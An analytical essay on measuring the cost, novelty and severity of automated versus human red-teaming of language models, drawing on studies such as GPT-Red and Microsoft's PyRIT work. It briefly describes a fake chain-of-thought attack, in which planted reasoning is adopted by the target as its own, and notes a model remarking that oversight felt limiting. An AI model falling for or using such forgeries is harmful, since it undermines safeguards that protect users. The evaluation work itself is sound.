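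### The fake chain of thought

The best-known claim that an automated red-teamer found a novel attack concerns GPT-Red and what OpenAI calls a *fake chain of thought*. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. GPT-Red planted text that resembled the target model's reasoning, and the target treated it as its own earlier conclusions. Chris Choquette-Choo, one of the researchers, told MIT Technology Review that it was like telling someone that 1+1=3 and that they had already verified it.

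OpenAI found that this kind of attack appeared only later in training, after simpler ones such as fake system messages. A shorter training run would have cost less and still produced plenty of successful attacks, but might have missed this kind. A developer who judged the training by cost per success could easily have stopped too early.

OpenAI's researchers said they had not seen GPT-Red's attack before. After MIT Technology Review published its story, a second team said it had come up with a very similar attack, which it called chain-of-thought forgery, at around the same time. That attack was part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI replied that GPT-Red had discovered its version before the other team first mentioned theirs in a blog post. OpenAI has since updated its paper to acknowledge the concurrent work, but still describes the attack as "independently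 novel" at the time of discovery.

OpenAI's reply doesn't establish who found the attack first. It compares the date of GPT-Red's discovery with the date of the other team's blog post, and the other team must have found the attack before writing about it. Both teams may well have found it independently. But if a discovery is novel only when nobody else knows of the attack, at most one of theirs was novel.

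### Four measures of novelty

A tester could measure novelty in several ways, and they don't agree about GPT-Red's attack or about the strategies in Nasr and colleagues' search.

The easiest measure of novelty to automate is distance from known prompts. A program computes an embedding of each new attack and measures its distance from the nearest one in a collection of old attacks. This mostly measures wording. The search by Nasr and colleagues tried different languages, encodings and formats, including poems and bullet points. An old trick in an unusual encoding would probably be far from anything in the collection, while a fake chain of thought in ordinary English might be closer to known attacks even if its idea was newer.

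Technique labels ignore such superficial differences. Dziemian and colleagues' list of 27 strategies from the late-2025 Arena includes planting fake reasoning for the agent to adopt, so by that list GPT-Red's attack is a version of something people were already doing. The label is broad, though, and GPT-Red's version combined several elements, including realistic search results and an invented policy. Whether the attack counts as new also depends on the list's date. A list from 2024 might have had no suitable category, and a hurried reviewer would have put the attack in the nearest one.

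Experts can recognise a new idea in familiar words, but they only know what they have read or seen. The GPT-Red team specialises in attacks on language models, yet its initial claim still needed an update about the other team's work. Nasr and colleagues said only that they had noticed no completely new strategy "at a glance". A proper search of the literature would take longer, and its cost should be included in the cost per novel failure.

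Paying only the first person to report a failure settles novelty without a debate about ideas, but it does so by the order in which reports arrive. If the hackathon team and OpenAI's researchers had both entered the same bounty, one would have received the whole reward and the other nothing, despite similar discoveries. The sponsor would record one payment for one failure, and its accounts would omit the losing side's labour.

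The choice of measure can completely change the cost per novel technique. Suppose GPT-Red's training cost $5 million, as in the earlier invented example, and the fake chain of thought was its only new technique. The cost is $5 million per novel technique if we use the researchers' judgement, but undefined if we use the Arena's list, because then there are no novel techniques. Neither result would show that OpenAI wasted the money, since its main purpose was to make its models more robust.

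Checking findings against a list of known vulnerabilities creates a further bias. Conde and colleagues point out that a real vulnerability counts as a false positive if it is missing from the list. The most novel findings are the most likely to be missing. They recommend that experts regularly review unmatched findings and add the real ones to the list. Without that review, the method that finds the most unfamiliar failures could appear to have the worst precision.

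### A claim of 3.9 times

Severity and novelty both feature in a striking claim from December 2025. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Red-Teaming Framework for Large Language Model Security Assessment*, report that their automated system found 47 distinct vulnerabilities in a model with 20 billion parameters, while human experts found 12. They call this a 3.9-fold improvement in the discovery rate. Their results allow a recount by severity:

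| | Experts | Automated system | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures | 12 | 47 | 3.9 |
| High severity | 8 | 21 | 2.6 |
| Lower severity | 4 | 26 | 6.5 |
| Novel | 3 | 12 | 4.0 |

Two-thirds of the experts' findings were of high severity, compared with 45% of the system's. Severity weights therefore reduce the system's lead. If a high-severity failure has weight *w* and the others have weight 1, the ratio of weighted findings is

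$$\frac{26+21w}{4+8w}$$

This falls from 3.9 at equal weights to 2.8 when *w* is 10, and approaches 2.6 as *w* grows. On the published counts, no severity weight would put the experts ahead.

The counts aren't enough to determine how weighting failures by both severity and novelty would change the result. All, some or none of the system's 12 novel findings could be of high severity, and the same is true of the experts' three.

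The human baseline is also hard to interpret. Wei and colleagues used three experts, each with more than five years' experience, who "performed 8-hour testing sessions". Their protocol included brainstorming in six categories, free exploration and checking one another's work. The reported discovery rates, 1.5 failures an hour for the experts and 5.9 for the system, both imply eight hours in total. But if each expert worked an eight-hour session, they spent 24 hours between them and found 0.5 failures an hour.

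That makes it puzzling that Wei and colleagues also say the system saves 3.9 hours of expert time per vulnerability. It can't save 3.9 hours on a vulnerability that took experts two hours to find, or 40 minutes at the reported rate of 1.5 an hour. A saving that large would require the experts to have worked at least 47 hours in total, which doesn't fit the reported rate.

The system's reported cost, including API charges, is $12.50 per vulnerability, or about $588 for all 47. At an illustrative $100 an hour, 24 hours of expert time would cost $2,400, or $200 per failure, which is 16 times the system's cost per failure. For high-severity failures alone, the experts would cost $300 per failure and the system $28, so the ratio falls to about 11.

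Omitted costs could erase this advantage. If the system's total bill were $6,300, each of its 21 high-severity failures would cost $300, the same as the experts'. About $5,700 in omitted expenses would bring the bill to that total, which is 57 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Building a system with four modules and an evolutionary search probably took much longer, though its developers could spread that cost over later exercises. Two experts also confirmed each of the 47 findings. If each expert spent 15 minutes per finding, at the same rate, this would add $50 per failure, four times the claimed cost.

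The severity ratings look doubtful. Wei and colleagues rate one case of "data exfiltration" as highly severe. The model produced a credit card number and a patient's medical record, but by their own account the data were fabricated, so nobody could misuse them. In another case they rate as highly severe, the model had been told that nobody was watching and replied that it found human oversight somewhat limiting. That might be worth investigating, but a reply to such a leading question is weak evidence of a hidden goal.

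Wei and colleagues also call their target model, GPT-OSS-20B, "hypothetical", but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is a real open-source model and was the target in the hackathon that produced chain-of-thought forgery. This confusion makes it hard to have much confidence in the 47 failures the paper reports as measured. The 3.9 figure is useful for showing how severity can change a ratio, but it is a poor basis for a budget.

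### Arbitrary weights

Nobody can prove that a severe failure should count as much as 100 minor ones instead of 50 or 500. But counting every failure equally is also a choice of weights, and it is usually hard to defend because it treats a severe failure the same as a minor one.

A developer can instead estimate a range for the weight and check whether the break-even weight falls inside it. One way is to compare expected losses, meaning the chance that somebody exploits or encounters a failure multiplied by the damage it would cause. If a minor failure has an expected loss of $50 and a severe one between $500 and $10,000, a severe failure counts for 10 to 200 times as much as a minor one. In the illustration at the start of this section, the break-even weight is 295, so the attacker model is cheaper by a factor of 7.3 at a weight of 10 and 1.1 at a weight of 200. Because it is cheaper across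 the whole range, the developer doesn't need to settle on an exact weight.

If the expected loss from a severe failure could be anywhere from $5,000 to $100,000, the weight ranges from 100 to 2,000, which includes the break-even point. People might then cost 1.5 times as much as the attacker model or only 0.8 times as much. The comparison is therefore unresolved, and the developer would learn more by studying the severe failures than by calculating the costs more precisely.

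More levels of severity make the break-even point depend on more than one choice. Suppose that 10 of the attacker model's 200 minor failures were really of medium severity, as were four of the people's 10. If a medium failure has weight *v* and a severe one has weight *w*, the costs are equal when

$$3(190+10v+2w) = 6+4v+8w$$

which simplifies to *w* = 282 + 13*v*. If a medium failure is worth 10 minor ones, a severe failure has to be worth 412 before people are cheaper. If it is worth 50, the figure is 932. A reader who disagrees with the developer about medium failures can still work out the result, provided that the developer publishes the spending and the number of failures at each level.

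## Failures that differ in kind

Severity weights compare failures by the damage they could do, but failures also differ in how they come about. The bakery's assistant might name the secret ingredient after a tester tries 400 phrasings. It might also tell a customer with a nut allergy that the ginger cake is safe when it contains almonds. The customer can get that wrong answer without attacking the assistant, and a search aimed at the ingredient would miss it.

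If people mostly find one kind of failure and attacker models another, a single cost ratio can mislead. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A ratio of two costs per failure makes sense only if "one failure" means the same thing on both sides.
2. People and attacker models find different kinds of failure.
3. There is no agreed exchange rate between the kinds.
4. The ratio therefore depends on the mix of failures each method found, as well as on how efficiently it found them.

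An invented example shows how much the mix of failures can affect the average cost. An attacker model and people each have $10,000, and both find leaked secrets for $100 each and dangerous wrong answers for $1,000 each. The attacker model spends $9,000 on secrets and $1,000 on wrong answers, so it finds 90 secrets and one wrong answer. People spend $1,000 on secrets and $9,000 on wrong answers, so they find 10 secrets and nine wrong answers. The average cost per failure is $110 for the attacker model and $526 for people. People look 4.8 times as expensive, even though both methods cost the same for each kind of failure.

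The first premise is hard to dispute. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* notes that current methods (2025) have no standard definition of success. Managers can compare averages over unlike cases, such as the cost per patient in two hospitals, only if the mix of cases is similar or someone adjusts for it. Whether cost per failure is a fair way to compare automated and human red-teaming therefore depends largely on whether the two methods find different kinds of failure.

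### Kinds of failure

Testers often receive a goal and look for a new way to reach it, as GPT-Red did with its fake chain of thought. They can also find a harm that nobody had listed. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, give an example from GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations. Red-teamers found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. A judge reading a transcript would have missed this. OpenAI then built automated tests that detect departures from the assistant's preset voice.

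A single bad reply also differs from a jailbreak that works across many requests. One strange phrasing might get one recipe out of the bakery's assistant, while a universal jailbreak would get all of them. Counting each as one failure favours whichever red-teaming method produces more one-off bad replies.

Some failures occur only with an artificial prompt, while others occur in ordinary use. The allergy answer is the second kind, and it could hurt someone who was not trying to misuse the assistant.

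Finally, a program can verify some failures, such as an agent sending money to the wrong account. Verifying others takes a doctor, or someone who knows what a phrase implies in Lagos. These distinctions group failures differently. The allergy answer arises in ordinary use and may be on nobody's list, but a program could easily check it once somebody thought of the question.

### Microsoft's 100 products

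*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team had tested over 100 products in more than 80 operations by October 2024. Fully manual testing had become impractical, so the team built PyRIT, a free toolkit that generates prompts, runs attacks and scores replies. The team says PyRIT helped it find important vulnerabilities faster and cover more of the risks.

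Several of Microsoft's red-teaming cases would be hard to automate. Testers played users in distress, such as someone who had lost a loved one, in multi-turn conversations. Microsoft is writing guidelines for these tests with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, because acceptable replies are hard to define.

In another operation, the team asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. A single picture of a male boss isn't a failure, but a set in which nearly every boss is male would be. A judge that scored the images one at a time would therefore report no failures.

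The team also found a way into a video-processing application through an outdated software component. This was a conventional security flaw, so an attacker model that only writes prompts could not have found it, regardless of budget.

Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is "probably worse" when an innocent user encounters it than when an attacker does, yet most research assumes an attacker. Cost comparisons that count only successful attacks have the same bias.

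These lessons come from experience rather than a controlled comparison, and the cases include no cost per failure for either method. They show that people found such failures, but not how many an automated system would have missed on the same task.

### Languages and expert subjects

Human testers are thought to have a particular advantage over automated methods in finding failures that depend on language and culture. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), a study of Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, reports in its review of earlier work that automated methods still do worse than people where cultural nuance matters. *Going PLACES* (2026) let local testers of image generators write prompts in their preferred languages, and some mixed English and local words in the same prompt. Many earlier exercises had restricted testers to English or to set topics.

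Hiring people doesn't guarantee this knowledge, though. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who study red-teaming. One argued that multilingual is not the same as multicultural, and none reported working on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science.

Some evidence also favours automation. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites MM-ART, an automated method that found up to 195% more failures in multi-turn non-English conversations than in single English prompts, though this comparison changes both the language and the number of turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch and found that English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well. Those languages are widely used, so the result may not hold for Yoruba.

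*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* argues that a test built from a specification rarely turns up harms that the specification left out. It says this view would be refuted if an attacker model limited to an English-centred list of harms found local, non-Western harms as often as local evaluators do. The failures MM-ART found don't settle the question, because they could all fall under harms already on an English list.

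Even when an attacker model produces a failure, the model judging it may miss it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that model judges work well for simple tasks such as recognising hate speech, but less well in medicine and cybersecurity. However, recognising hate speech isn't simple in every language. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) tested two 2025 guard models, which screen text for harm, on Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. The models missed 72% and 77% of implicit hate. With such a judge, each detected failure would cost about four times as much as with a perfect judge, however good the attacker was.

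In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts checked an automated judge on 270 replies. The judge missed 26 harmful replies, often because the harm was subtle. The reported precision of 94.4% implies about 194 real violations, so the judge missed roughly 13% of them. The paper gives the miss rate as one violation in ten, but 26 is 9.6% of all the replies, including harmless ones.

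### Different instructions

Some of the difference between people and attacker models may come from their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 human exercises and 190 automated methods. Instructions for people typically open with an objective and often list prohibited actions, while those for attacker models typically assign a role and often include a statement that no ethical constraints apply.

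To measure the effect of wording, the researchers rewrote five real sets of instructions to name different harms at different levels of detail. They gave all 45 versions to the same attacker model and ran 22,500 attacks on five targets. Changing the type of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target. Against GLM-5.2, one of the stronger targets, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only "physical harm", and about 5% when the instructions named a more specific harm. At the same price per attack, each success would cost more than twice as much with the specific wording.

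Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they didn't, a difference that would cut the cost per success by a third. This part of the evidence is weaker because the examples came with the original five sets and may have coincided with other differences. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show how wording affects human red-teamers.

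Feffer and colleagues conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't show that a model is free of harms the instructions never mentioned. If organisers tell people to explore but give an attacker model a list of goals, the people will find more unlisted harms than the attacker model, partly because their instructions were different.

### How much the findings overlap

When the organiser sets the goals, people and automation often succeed at the same ones. Nasr and colleagues used 29 scenarios for both methods. Both succeeded in 20 of them, and only people succeeded in the other nine.

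The overlap was even greater on the 30 Crucible puzzles. Mulla and colleagues report that both typed and automated approaches solved 27 of them. Only automation solved "deeptweak" and "popcorn", and only typing solved "squeeze3". Even these three are weak evidence of a difference in kind, because only about two people tried automation on "squeeze3" and about four relied on typing for "popcorn".

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* offers a more open-ended comparison, though the target was a university computer network rather than a language model. Ten professionals received $2,000 each and found 49 distinct vulnerabilities, or $408 per vulnerability. Two versions of an AI agent called ARTEMIS worked on the same network. In the ten hours that counted, one found six valid vulnerabilities for about $182 ($30 each) and the other found nine for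 about $590 ($66 each). The professionals cost between 6 and 13 times as much per vulnerability.

The low-cost agents missed one of the network's most serious flaws. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to run commands on a Windows machine through a remote-control page. ARTEMIS, which had trouble with graphical interfaces, reported minor faults on the same page and moved on. But both versions of ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that none of the professionals did, because they gave up when modern browsers wouldn't load its page. Even if that had been the only new discovery, the cheaper version's $182 would have been less than the $408 that people cost on average.

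These differences may not last. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so it seems to have lacked ideas about where to look rather than the skill to exploit them. Better control of a browser could also move the Windows flaw into the agent's range. The second premise is therefore true of particular systems and assignments, and someone has to check it each time. (The agents' bills also exclude the staff who watched every session.)

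### The cost of what the other method missed

The *incremental cost* of a method is its spending divided by the failures that only it found. In an invented exercise, automation finds 60 failures for $6,000 and people find 20 for $20,000. The averages are $100 and $1,000, so people look ten times as expensive. Four failures appear on both lists, which leaves 16 that only people found:

$$\text{incremental cost of people} = \frac{20{,}000}{20-4} = \$1{,}250$$

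The 56 failures that only automation found cost $107 each. A developer who has already run the automated exercise should compare $1,250 with the value of finding one of the 16 failures that automation missed. Automation's average of $100 per failure is irrelevant to that choice, because automation found none of those 16 for its $6,000. More spending on automation might find some of them, but the exercise provides no estimate of what each would cost.

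The ratio of ten is the same whatever the overlap, while the incremental cost of people can vary enormously:

| Failures found by both | Only people found | Incremental cost of people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | $1,000 |
| 4 | 16 | $1,250 |
| 10 | 10 | $2,000 |
| 19 | 1 | $20,000 |
| 20 | 0 | No new failures at any price |

### Estimating what both missed

The overlap can also suggest how many failures remain. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next. This is called *capture–recapture*. If the two catches contain *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> fish and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

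$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 20}{4} = 300$$

Automation found four of the 20 failures that human red-teamers found, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all failures, the total would be 300, since it found 60. The two methods together found 76 distinct failures, so 224 would remain undiscovered.

This estimate assumes that the automated search is as likely to find a failure that people found as any other failure. The assumption is false if the methods look for different kinds of failure. Suppose the target has 120 failures, of which a program can check 90 and the other 30 require knowledge of a local culture. Automation finds 60 of the 90 and none of the 30. People find 14 of the 30 and six of the 90, including four that automation also found. The totals are still 60, 20 and four, so the formula still gives 300, two and a half times the true number.

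Estimating the two kinds of failure separately is more informative. For failures that a program can check, the formula gives 60 × 6 / 4 = 90, which is correct. For cultural failures, it gives 0 / 0, because automation found none and so its findings cannot overlap with the human ones.

Other errors make the estimate too low. If some failures are easy for both methods to find, the overlap grows and the estimate shrinks. The calculation also leaves out failures that neither method could ever find. Chance affects the estimate too, since an overlap of two instead of four would give 600, and an overlap of six would give 200.

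### Trading one kind for another

One objection to the third premise is that developers have to compare the kinds of failure anyway, because money spent on a Yoruba speaker can't be spent on computation. Every budget therefore implies how much finding one kind is worth relative to another.

This is true, but a budget usually shows only a limit on how much a developer values one kind of failure relative to another. If automation could keep finding new failures at $107 each, a developer who pays $1,250 for one that only people find must value it at least as much as about 12 of the automated ones, but might value it as much as 1,000. These relative values can also differ between developers, so a health service and a games studio could look at the same 76 failures and reasonably choose different methods.

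The rate can also change with the number of failures. If one dangerous allergy answer is enough to delay a release, a second has little effect on the decision, so no fixed value per failure can describe both.

The penetration-testing study set a rate by giving a critical vulnerability eight points and the most trivial kind one, then adding points for technical complexity. The person with the highest severity score, 64, came fourth overall. The winner scored 44 for severity but found more complex attacks. The network's owner would probably care more about severity than complexity.

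The third premise therefore holds in a modest form. Decision-makers can and do weigh different kinds of failure against each other, but a published ratio implicitly counts every failure equally. Readers can't apply their own weights unless they know how many failures of each kind each method found.

### Purpose and the right unit

The developer's purpose determines what to count. Training data rewards volume, so each successful attack has value even if it resembles the last. Someone who has to fix the target needs distinct causes, and someone deciding whether to release it needs to know the worst that could happen. The invented exercise might look like this for the bakery:

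| Purpose | What counts | Automation ($6,000) | People ($20,000) | People's cost divided by automation's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Successful attacks | 3,000 at $2 each | 100 at $200 each | 100 |
| Fixing | Distinct causes | 12 at $500 each | 10 at $2,000 each | 4 |
| Release | Worst failure found | A leaked recipe | A wrong allergy answer | None |

For the release decision, the useful comparison is between a leaked recipe and a customer in hospital. Dividing $20,000 by anything doesn't help.

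Some red-teaming serves a purpose that counting failures doesn't measure. Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment among OpenAI's reasons for hiring outsiders, because it makes the results easier to trust. An outside expert may provide this benefit even without finding any failures.

### Repeat tests and rare failures

A count of new discoveries understates two large advantages of automation. The first is that it can repeat a test on every version of a model. Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from a single exercise may not apply after the model changes, and that human red-teaming takes a lot of time and money. Running all 76 failures from the invented exercise 50 times each would take 3,800 attempts, or $57 at AutoRISE's lowest price of 1.5 cents. Having a person spend three minutes on each reply to the 14 cultural attacks, at $20 an hour, would add $700. The total of $757 is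 less than 4% of $20,000, although these runs only test for failures the developer already knows about.

People often supply the starting material for automated tests. When OpenAI tested its image generator DALL-E 3, open-ended human testing exposed gaps in areas such as misleading images and self-harm. OpenAI then used GPT-4 to expand the testers' prompts into a much larger set for an automated test. A count of the resulting failures would attribute most of them to automation, even though people had found the gaps.

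Automation can also find failures that are too rare for people to find by chance. Being fairly sure of seeing a one-in-100,000 failure takes 300,000 attempts, which would cost $4,500 at AutoRISE's price. The crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study managed about ten conversations an hour, so they would need 30,000 hours, or more than 14 years of full-time work, and at least $450,000 in pay. A person who understands the target might think of the right prompt much sooner, but not reliably.

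Repetition also makes individual findings more convincing. At the DEF CON event that CSET described, participants had to show that a prompt was statistically likely to produce a bad reply. Software that sent the same prompt many times made this much less tedious.

### What a fair report contains

A fair report begins with the red-teaming instructions, because they limit what either method could find. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recommends describing the instructions' main features if the full text would be dangerous to publish. It also offers a bank of questions for planning red-teaming exercises. The report should also distinguish harms that testers looked for and didn't find from harms they never looked for.

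It needs the judge's error rates as well. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends reporting false-alarm and miss rates for each language, with the number of cases and a confidence interval. *CLExEval* (2026) offers a useful check for specialist subjects. It collected 142 medical answers that human experts had scored as failures, gave four judge models the correct diagnosis, and measured how often the judges approved the answers anyway.

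*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports discovery rate, coverage, severity, false positives, reproducibility and novelty as separate measures. That is better than one score, but none of the six is cost or overlap with human findings. A cost table by kind would supply both. For the invented exercise with 76 failures, it might look like this:

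| | A program can check | Needs cultural knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Automation: spending | $5,400 | $600 |
| Automation: failures | 60 | 0 |
| Automation: average cost | $90 | No price shown |
| People: spending | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| People: failures | 6 | 14 |
| People: average cost | $833 | $1,071 |
| Found by both | 4 | 0 |
| Only people found | 2 | 14 |
| Incremental cost of people | $2,500 | $1,071 |

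The single incremental cost of $1,250 obscured a large difference between kinds of failure. Using people to find more failures that a program can check was expensive, at $2,500 each, but each new cultural failure they found cost less than half as much.

The table should also give each method's marginal cost, since returns diminish. If only five of automation's 60 failures turned up exactly once, the next new one would cost about $1,080 ($5,400/5), twelve times the average. On these figures, using people to find another cultural failure might cost no more than using automation to find another checkable one.

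Automation's cost per cultural failure is also uncertain, because the developer spent only $600 on the automated search and found none. If each failure cost $200 to find, that budget would be expected to find three, but would find none about 5% of the time by chance. The result therefore rules out costs below about $200 per failure with 95% confidence, but not a cost of $500, which is less than half the $1,071 per failure for people. To conclude with the same confidence that automation costs more than people, the developer would have to spend about $3,200 without finding a single failure.
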